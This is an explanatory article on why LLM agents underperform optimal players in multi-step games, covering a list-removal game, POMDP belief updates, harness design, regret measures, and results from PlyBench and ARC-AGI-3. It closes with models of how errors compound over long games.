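# Why LLM agents fall short of oracle performance in multi-step games

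## How a language model plays a game of many moves

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to something it can act on, such as a website, a code repository or a game, and feeding it the result of each action. In a long game, this cycle may run hundreds of times before the outcome is known. Researchers then compare the outcome with that of an oracle, a player or solver that acts optimally or nearly so. LLM agents often do worse than the oracle, sometimes in games where each move looks trivial. The agent may have misunderstood the game, lost track of earlier moves, picked a move partly by chance, or simply chosen badly. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside one turn.

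Much of the controlled evidence comes from games because their rules are exact, and programmers can easily encode the rules and rewards, as *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) notes. A program can also check play against the true position, without a person or a second model to judge it. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle images as well as text, uses this approach. Experimenters can also set the length of a game.

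### One turn of play

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game small enough to follow by hand. The agent receives an initial list and a target list. The target holds some of the initial list's elements in the same order, and the agent has to remove the rest. It can do this only by calling pop(index), which removes the element at the given position, counting from zero. Every removal shifts the later elements down by one position. The agent must also work from left to right. Once it has removed an element, it can no longer remove anything before that point, and trying to do so produces an error. When the list matches the target, the agent calls done.

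A turn begins when the environment, the program that runs the game, sends an observation. In a text adventure, this can be quite informative. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that enters "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden. In the list game, the observation is only a line such as "move successful" and does not include the list. After the first move, only the environment has the current list, so the agent has to work it out.

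The observation goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as the model plus its harness. The harness builds the prompt, the text that the model will read, which here contains the rules, the two starting lists, and the history of past moves and replies. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines which tools the model may call, where the agent's records are stored, what happens after a failure, and when play stops.

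The model then writes its response one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model then reads the chosen token along with all the earlier text to compute probabilities for the next one. The output usually starts with reasoning and ends with a move. Rakhsha and colleagues, for example, asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a single function call. The environment acts only on the call.

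The harness must now extract a move from this text. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a method for making agents explore more widely, treats this as a separate parsing step and marks the output as invalid if it cannot be read as a move or if the game does not allow that move. If the move is valid, the environment carries it out and updates the state of the game, and a new observation starts the next turn.

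### The same game in symbols

The standard mathematical description of such a game is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state. The agent's action changes the state, possibly with some randomness, and may earn a reward. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

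Rakhsha and colleagues write their games as $\langle S, A, O, T, \Omega, H, S_{goal} \rangle$. For the list game the symbols come to this:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is the current list plus the point of the last removal, since the left-to-right rule makes that point matter for what the agent may do next.
- $A$ is the set of actions: pop(0), pop(1) and so on, and done.
- $O$ is the set of observations, the short replies.
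- $T: S \times A \to S$ is the transition function, which gives the next state. It involves no chance here. In a game with dice it would give a probability for each possible next state.
- $\Omega: S \times A \to O$ is the observation function, which gives the reply.
- $H$ is the horizon, the largest number of turns allowed.
- $S_{goal}$ is the goal. The reward is 1 if the agent ends the game there within $H$ turns, and 0 otherwise.

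The agent is a policy, a rule that turns what it has read into probabilities for its next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text of the rules and the task, $h_{t-1}$ is the history before turn $t$, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The true state $s_t$ does not appear after the bar, so the agent can learn about it only from $x$ and $h_{t-1}$. Because the only reward is a 1 for completing the game, the agent's expected score equals its success rate, the share of games it completes. Other games give rewards along the way, and there the aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards.

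For a language model the policy sits on top of the token probabilities. If $\psi$ stands for the parser and $y$ for a complete output made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, then

$$\pi(a \mid x, h) = \sum_{y:\ \psi(y) = a} \ \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, h, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in that move. Two runs can reach the same move, such as pop(1), through different reasoning, while runs with the same history can diverge at a single token and end in different moves.

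### Belief

Chess players see the whole board, but players in most card games can't see each other's hands, so a good player keeps track of what the others might hold. An agent's belief is what it takes the state of the game to be, or the probabilities it gives to the possible states.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works through a small example. An agent is somewhere in a row of four squares, with the goal in the third. The other three look identical. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. At the start, it assigns probability $\tfrac13$ to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It steps east and does not see the goal. It can be on square 1 only if it started on square 1 or 2 and slipped, which has probability $0.1 \times \tfrac13 +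 0.1 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.067$. Squares 2 and 4 each get $0.9 \times \tfrac13 = 0.3$. Scaling the three numbers to sum to one gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the agent steps east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736.

The general rule has the same two parts, a prediction and then a correction by what the agent saw:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\ \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

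The sum gives the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$, given the old belief $b$. Here $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ after the agent lands in $s'$, so this factor gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The denominator normalizes the result.

A belief computed this way contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so an agent with the right belief could discard the history and play just as well. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action.

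An LLM agent normally uses a single model that reads one text and produces a move. Any belief about the game is either implicit in the model's computation or written out in its reasoning, and it can drift. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models playing the opening of a board game against themselves, where pieces vanished and reappeared between moves and the models gave a plausible explanation for each odd move.

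The list game should be easy in this respect. The agent knows the starting list and nothing random happens to it, so correct bookkeeping leaves only one possible list. The state counts as hidden only because the environment does not display it. Any uncertainty about it comes from the agent's bookkeeping or from information the harness left out.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

A language model playing the list game does not remember the last move the way a person does. Nothing that happens in a game changes the model itself. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers who use its Messages interface to send the full conversation every time. On turn 40, the model reads the rules and the first 39 turns as it would read any other document, provided the harness has supplied them. Some services store the conversation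 so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input on each new request.

The context window limits how much the harness can supply. It is the largest number of tokens that a single request can hold, counting the input, the answer and any reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of a million tokens, and its older models have one of 200,000. A list game with thirty removals stays far below these limits. A game that sends a full grid of symbols after every action can reach them, and the harness then has to shorten the history. It can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or replace the long history with a shorter version meant to keep what matters (compaction).

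Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may contain the only explicit statement of the agent's plan or its beliefs about the game. The model doesn't automatically see this reasoning on the next turn. Anthropic's interface keeps it by default for recent models and removes it for older ones.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a list of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at every move.

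The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the later model's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that retained its reasoning and compacted long histories. An agent's score therefore measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly.

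### Three turns of the list game, and four ways to lose it

In a made-up instance, the initial list is [7, 3, 9, 4, 1, 8] and the target is [3, 4, 8], so 7, 9 and 1, at indexes 0, 2 and 4, must be removed. Each removal shifts the later elements down by one, so if the numbers are removed from left to right, the correct index for each is its original index minus the number of removals already made.

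| Turn | True list before the move | Correct move | True list after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [7, 3, 9, 4, 1, 8] | pop(0) | [3, 9, 4, 1, 8] |
| 2 | [3, 9, 4, 1, 8] | pop(1) | [3, 4, 1, 8] |
| 3 | [3, 4, 1, 8] | pop(2) | [3, 4, 8] |

A fourth call, done, wins the game. The agent never sees the two columns of true lists, except for the first entry.

The model can form a false belief about the list on turn 2. The initial list is still in the prompt, with the 9 at index 2, and the model may use that position without allowing for the shift. It then calls pop(2) and removes the 4 instead. The move is legal, so a bare "move successful" doesn't reveal the mistake, and no action can put the 4 back. If the model now believes the list is [3, 4, 1, 8], when it is really [3, 9, 1, 8], it calls pop(2), which correctly removes the 1, and then calls done. The final list is [3, 9, 8] and the score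 is zero, though only one of the four calls differs from the winning sequence.

An unlucky draw can produce the same move. Suppose the model reasons correctly that the 9 is now at index 1, and after writing "pop(" it gives the token "1" a probability of 97% and the token "2" a probability of 2%. About one time in fifty, the sampler will pick "2", and the transcript will show sound reasoning followed by a call that contradicts it. The unlucky draw can also happen earlier, during the reasoning ("the 9 is now at index 2"), and the rest of the text may then follow logically from the error. In the transcript, this error looks like a false belief, and in a sense it has become one, since the later reasoning relies on it.

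As an example of a lost record, suppose both opening moves were correct but the harness shows the model only the rules, the starting lists and the most recent exchange. On turn 3 the model sees pop(1) and "move successful", but not the earlier pop(0). If it reasons carefully from that evidence, it gets [7, 9, 4, 1, 8], a list that has never existed in this game, and it seems to have already removed the 3. If it continues, the next surplus element will appear to be the 9 at index 1, but index 1 of the real list holds the 4.

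The agent can choose badly without any of this. On turn 1, it can see the whole list and knows the rules. It calls pop(2), which removes the 9. The 9 does have to be removed, but the agent can no longer reach the 7, because the 7 is to the left of the removed number.

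## What an oracle is and how the distance from it is measured

The list game has a perfect oracle, a program of a few lines that keeps a copy of the true list and removes the unwanted elements from left to right. An agent that wins 70% of its games is 30 percentage points short of that program, and 100% was certainly possible. Few games have such a simple and perfect oracle. In other games, the reference player may be a program that sees hidden cards, a search program that sometimes errs, or a handful of people who tried the game once. The meaning of a shortfall depends on the reference player.

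### Solvers, planners, search programs and people

For a small game with nothing hidden, a program can work out the best move exactly. The standard method for two players is minimax. The program follows every line of play to its end, scores each ending as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then works backwards. On the player's own turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the player can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst one the opponent can choose:

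$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v(s_a) & \text{on the player's turn} \\ \min_a v(s_a) & \text{on the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. In Nim, for example, players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and in the common version whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose two piles are left, one with a single object and one with two. If the player takes either whole pile, the opponent takes the other and wins. If the player takes one object from the pile of two, two single objects remain, so the opponent has to take one and the player wins by taking the other. The position is therefore worth +1, and exactly one of its three moves is optimal.

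In a game with no hidden information, an agent that does worse than minimax from the same position against the same perfect opponent has made a mistake, because a better move was available. But minimax assumes an opponent who never errs. Against a weaker opponent, minimax play guarantees at least the minimax value, and an agent may be able to do better. In a lost Nim position, for example, every move is optimal under minimax, even if some are much harder for the opponent to answer correctly.

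In games with hidden information, programmers often let the reference player see what the agent can't. A clairvoyant oracle for a card game sees every hand, and the reference planner in a team bomb-defusal game (discussed later under hallucination) has all the players' information. Such a player is comparatively easy to build because it doesn't have to deal with hidden information, the hardest part of the game. The agent does, so it can fall short of the reference player without making a mistake.

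Other games have too many lines of play for a program to follow them all in a reasonable amount of computation. A common substitute is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many games from the current position with largely random moves, tracks how each first move turned out, and spends more of its remaining simulations on the moves that have done well. With a limited number of simulations, MCTS sometimes misjudges a position, so an agent that beats it may still be far from perfect, although one that loses to it from a position that good play would have won or drawn must have made a mistake.

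A human baseline is how well a particular group of people did under particular conditions, measured without calculating the best move. An agent that falls below it did worse than those people, but the gap doesn't measure how much better anyone could have done.

### Regret, and how much of it the agent could have avoided

Regret is the oracle's expected score minus the agent's. "Expected" means averaged over everything random, including the deal of the cards and the agent's own sampling. When the oracle is clairvoyant, it helps to put a third player in between, one who plays as well as anyone could with only the agent's information. The expected score of this player is the attainable optimum. Writing $V$ for an expected score and $\pi$ for the agent's policy,

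$$\underbrace{V^{\text{clair}} - V^{\pi}}_{\text{regret}} \;=\; \underbrace{(V^{\text{clair}} - V^{*})}_{\text{cost of missing information}} \;+\; \underbrace{(V^{*} - V^{\pi})}_{\text{the agent's own shortfall}}$$

Suppose a prize worth 1 point is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The player can open a door immediately or give up 0.1 points to find out where the prize is first. The clairvoyant oracle already knows where it is and scores 1. A player without that knowledge averages 0.5 by guessing and 0.9 by looking first, so the attainable optimum is 0.9. An agent that averages 0.8 has a regret of 0.2 relative to the oracle, but half of that is unavoidable for any player who doesn't start out knowing where the prize is.

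Regret alone does not identify the agent's error, because different errors can produce the same score. An agent that always looks but then opens the wrong door in one game out of ten averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that always opens the right door after looking, but skips the look in a quarter of its games, also averages 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The first agent misuses the information it gets from looking, while the second makes a bad decision about whether to look.

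The split also depends on the rules. If looking lowers the score by $c$, the attainable optimum is the larger of $1 - c$ and 0.5, so the regret due to missing information is $c$ or 0.5, whichever is smaller. When $c$ is 0.6, guessing is optimal, but an agent that guesses still has a regret of 0.5 against the clairvoyant oracle.

These limits apply only to averages. In a single game, a player who makes a lucky guess scores 1, which is more than the attainable optimum. A short run of games can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is.

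In tic-tac-toe, the clairvoyant oracle sees nothing that the agent can't, so all the regret comes from the agent's play. This is also true of the list game, where a careful player can always reconstruct the list. For most games with real hidden information, the attainable optimum is very hard to calculate because the solver has to find the best move for every belief a player might hold, not just for every state. Researchers then have only the clairvoyant score and the agent's score, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from hidden information and how much from the agent's play.

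### PlyBench: one set of games, several measures

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) avoids that problem by using games with no hidden information. Its test framework, PlyBench, has language models play tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four against three opponents: one that moves at random, an MCTS program, and, in tic-tac-toe and Nim only, a minimax player that picks at random among equally good moves. The MCTS program had a budget of 1,000 simulations for tic-tac-toe and Nim and 5,000 for Connect Four. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, each model played each opponent 100 times, moving first in half of the games. The paper also tries to improve play by giving a model a memory of past games, a method covered in the later discussion of bad choices.

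Two of the nine models show how much the choice of measure matters. Here are their results from 100 games of tic-tac-toe against the minimax player, with illegal moves counted as losses:

| Measure | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate (a draw counts as success) | 76% | 100% |
| Step accuracy | 88% | 100% |
| Regret (win = 1, draw = 0, loss = −1) | 0.24 | 0 |

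Win rate against a perfect opponent is useless as a measure in tic-tac-toe, since nobody can beat a perfect player. It is also easy to misread in Nim, where a perfect agent may win only half its games. PlyBench starts Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and from there the player who moves second can always win. A perfect agent that moves first in half of 100 games will therefore win exactly 50 against a perfect opponent. The three strongest models each won 50, while GPT-5 nano won 44.

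Against the fallible MCTS program, GPT-5.4 won 86 games of Nim and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100. GPT-5.4 may still have played without a mistake, because when it moves first it starts from a lost position and can win only if the MCTS program makes a mistake.

Regret has the advantage of an exact zero, but its size depends on how the experimenter scores outcomes. If a draw were worth half a point and a loss were worth zero, GPT-5 nano's regret would be 0.12.

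In tic-tac-toe, step accuracy adds surprisingly little information, even though it looks like the most detailed measure. Rada and Lisý count a move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it, and they exclude positions where every legal move is optimal, because those positions don't distinguish good players from bad ones. Once an agent blunders into a lost position against a perfect opponent, every move loses, so every move counts as optimal and the position is excluded. An agent can therefore make at most one counted mistake per game. This fits GPT-5 nano's results, with 24 games lost or forfeited and an error rate of 12%. Those figures imply about 200 counted moves, or about two chances per game to make a losing mistake.

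This also makes 88% less impressive than it sounds. Of the six smaller models, only Gemini 3 Flash came close to perfect, at 99.5%. The others scored between 88.0% and 95.6%. The stronger group did better, but GLM-5.2 still lost 9 of its 100 games against the minimax player, and GPT-5.4 lost 4.

### Disguising the rules to test for recall

Tic-tac-toe must appear many times in the text that these models learned from. A model could play it by remembering positions, and its mistakes might be lapses of memory. To test this, Rada and Lisý rewrote the rules but kept the underlying game the same. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a 3×3 magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a square. A harder version adds 5 to every number,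 which makes the winning total 30 and hides the familiar pattern. Another describes the game as crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps.

The table compares ordinary tic-tac-toe with the disguised version whose winning total is 30. The last column gives the share of the models' reasoning summaries for the disguised version that mentioned tic-tac-toe by name.

| Model | Step accuracy, ordinary | Step accuracy, disguised | Named the game |
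|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63% |

Three models got better and two got worse, by about 10 and 12 points. If the models were only reciting remembered positions, all of them should have got worse. Rada and Lisý conclude that the errors come mainly from reasoning at the moment of choice, not from faulty recall. Their best example is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which played almost perfectly while rarely naming the game. They acknowledge that a model can recognize a game without writing its name, so the last column is a minimum for how often the models recognized it.

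The models also wrote more tokens per move as the disguises got harder. Some of them may have played the strange version better because it made them think for longer, in which case the comparison reflects the longer thinking as well as the disguise. For GPT-OSS 120B, at least, the wording of the rules clearly mattered.

### What ten games of Connect Four can show

Connect Four has a much larger game tree, and here Rada and Lisý did not grade individual moves. They had the three strongest models play ten games against each of two opponents, five moving first and five moving second. All three beat the random player every time. Against MCTS they won nothing:

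| Model | Wins against MCTS | 95% interval for the win rate | Model's own moves per game (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 10.9 (6.9–14.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 13.9 (11.0–16.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 6.2 (3.7–8.7) |

The interval for the win rate is a Wilson interval, a standard choice that gives sensible bounds even when the count is zero. With no wins in $n$ games, its upper end is $z^2/(n + z^2)$, where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Ten games give $3.84/13.84 \approx 28\%$, and a hundred winless games would have given less than 4%. A model with a true win rate of 25% against this opponent would still lose or draw ten games in a row about 6% of the time. The result therefore rules out near-equality with the search program, but it doesn't establish that the models can never win, and it can't be used to rank the three by win rate.

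With perfect play, the first player in Connect Four wins on move 41. Each model moved first in five games and so started from a winning position, which means every loss in those games involved at least one mistake. In the other five games, a loss is weaker evidence of poor play because the model started from a theoretically lost position. But a second player who defends well can last 20 moves, and these models lasted 10.3 on average.

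Rada and Lisý read the short games as a sign that the models fail in the opening. That seems right for GLM-5.2, which often lost after about six moves of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged nearly 14 moves of its own, by which time about two thirds of the board's 42 spaces are full. Its losing move may still have come early, but we can't tell from the length of the game. Existing exact solvers for Connect Four could identify the move at which each game was lost.

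### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in which OpenAI's models did much better when they kept their reasoning, uses people as its reference. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the agent to combine lessons from earlier ones.

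The benchmark measures action efficiency: how many actions the agent needs, including the ones it spends finding out how the game works. Reasoning and tool calls are free. The Foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For level $l$ of a game, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the number of actions the agent took. The level score is

$$S_l = \left(\min\{h_l / a_l,\ 1.15\}\right)^2$$

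and an unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completed the first $k$, weights each level by its number:

$$E = \frac{\min\left(1 + 2 + \dots + k,\ \ S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + kS_k\right)}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

The final score is the average of $E$ over all the games.

Suppose the human baseline for the third level of a five-level game is 20 actions and the agent takes 25. Its level score is $(20/25)^2 = 0.64$. The level has a weight of 3 out of a total of 15, so it contributes $3/15 \times 0.64$, or 12.8 of the game's 100 points. With 40 actions the level score would fall to 0.25. With 16 actions the ratio would be 1.25, which the formula caps at 1.15 before squaring, giving about 1.32. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, which doesn't match its equation.) This surplus can offset slow play on another level, but the first term inside the minimum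 keeps it from offsetting unfinished levels. To save money, the Foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level scores at least 4%.

Different kinds of performance can produce the same score under this formula. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in 62.7% of the games and scoring zero in the rest.

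The formula borrows from Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that compares the robot's path with the shortest possible one. No robot can beat the shortest path, but ARC-AGI-3 replaces it with the number of actions in a fairly ordinary human performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and for each level the Foundation used the median number of actions among those who finished it. The participants were seeing the game for the first time, and they received a $5 bonus for finishing each game, regardless of how many actions they took.

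An agent can beat a baseline like that by being more careful than a typical successful player. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning retained, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Very little of this advantage shows in its score because of the caps. An exact optimum is the best average result any possible player could achieve, so if an agent appeared to beat it on average, the optimum must have been calculated wrongly. A score near 100% against the human baseline doesn't measure how far the model still is from the fewest actions possible.

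The Foundation partly answers that last question. It also estimates the "optimal playthrough", the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game, and records the "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fastest human result on each level, even when different players achieved them. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the difference between the two as the number of extra actions that exploration requires. This is close to the loss from missing information in the two-door game. The optimal playthrough corresponds to the clairvoyant oracle, but the best first run only roughly approximates the attainable optimum. People explore imperfectly, which biases it towards being too slow, but using the fastest of up to ten players on each level favours lucky guesses and biases it the other way.

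The score doesn't account for cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Where the gap stood in December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored half a percent. By November, a model had reached 100%. The scores below are for the semi-private set, the 55 unpublished games on which ARC Prize tests commercial models.

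| Model | Tested or listed (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

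ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels the notes-only harness described earlier "Standard" and the one that retains reasoning "Provider Adapter". The March and July figures come from the official setup of the time, which, like "Standard", gave the model no access to its earlier private reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists the July score as verified by ARC Prize.

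ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Standard scores of the three later models and the Provider Adapter scores of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists one score per model. It is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because the table's entries for the other two models match their Provider Adapter scores. The same table lists 99.09% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

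The ranking of the models depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. But most of the gain that took Astra to 99.9% in September must have come from the newer model. When OpenAI turned on the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the scores tripled, but from a base of at most 13%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the software too much credit for the September result.

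Many models still score very low. In October, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

A purpose-built harness can greatly improve a cheaper model's score. ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle with no internet access during evaluation, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files. The contest uses different games from the semi-private set, and entrants design their systems for this one benchmark,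 so these scores shouldn't be ranked with the commercial models' scores.

Scores on the 25 published games deserve the most caution. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on them with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and plans inside it. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with the stronger model and kept the higher score. The published games are also easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the published games by replaying human solutions.

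None of this shows whether the newest models have also caught up in games against an opponent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost to tree search at Connect Four, belong to the generation that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Rada and Lisý did not test GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

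## How small errors add up over many moves

GPT-5 nano has a step accuracy of 88% in tic-tac-toe and about two chances per game to make a losing mistake. This implies a success rate of $0.88^2$, or 77%, close to the 76% it achieved against the minimax player. With 50 such chances per game, the same step accuracy would bring success in only about one game in 600. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same combination of high step accuracy and low success in their games. The usual explanation is that small errors compound, but this depends on assumptions that only some games meet.

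### The compounding argument

The simplest version has four premises:

- The agent gets a step right with probability $p$.
- $p$ is the same at every step.
- The steps are independent, so what happened on one step doesn't change the odds on the next.
- The agent can't repair an error, so a single one loses the game.

The probability of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the horizon length, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

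$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is approximately $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic for this reason, since a rise in $p$ from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps but would let an agent play games ten times as long.

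For a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun prepared a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time). According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he argued that if each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, "assuming independence of errors".

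The argument is weaker for tokens than for moves. Many different texts end in the same move, so an odd token may do no harm, and a model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before it acts. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether real systems make independent errors that they can't recover from.

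Agents with the same step accuracy can have very different success rates, depending on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an agent plays 100 games of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors in total, for a step accuracy of 99%. If the errors fall at random, about 37 games will have none. If ten games have ten errors each, the other 90 will have none.

### Games in which an agent can recover

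To drop the no-repair premise, suppose that an agent that is on track goes off track with probability $e$ at each step, and an agent that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term covers agents that stay on track and the second covers those that return. In the long run $x$ settles at a value $x^*$ where the two flows balance, so $e\,x^* = r(1-x^*)$, which gives

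$$x^* = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.01$ and a recovery rate of $r = 0.2$ per step, the agent is on track about 95% of the time, however long the game lasts. An agent with the same error rate that cannot recover has less than a 1% chance of still being on track after 500 steps.

The effect of being on track 95% of the time depends on how the game is scored. If each step on track earns the same reward, the agent loses about 5% of the total possible reward. If only the final position counts, the agent succeeds 95% of the time. But if every step must be right, recovering from an error doesn't help, and the success rate is still $p^t$.

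Many games have both recoverable and irreversible errors. If one in ten of this agent's errors is irreversible, it will have lost half its games after roughly 700 steps, even though it recovers from all its other errors. In a long enough game, the irreversible errors decide the outcome, so the average error rate is the wrong measure to use.

A wrong removal in the list game can't be undone. A losing mistake in tic-tac-toe is also final against a perfect opponent, although a weaker opponent may make a mistake that lets the agent recover. An agent that goes south by mistake in a text adventure can usually go north again. Mistakes in ARC-AGI-3 are also fairly easy to recover from, since some of its games have an undo action and a wasted move often only lowers the agent's efficiency.

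Being able to undo an error doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answering without private reasoning. The model had to number the records in a long ledger, adding one each time. At about step 100, Serval changed the model's latest answer in its history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. In another 20 runs, each new message included the last correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. An environment that replies only "move successful" doesn't show the agent the true state, which is what allowed the model to recover.

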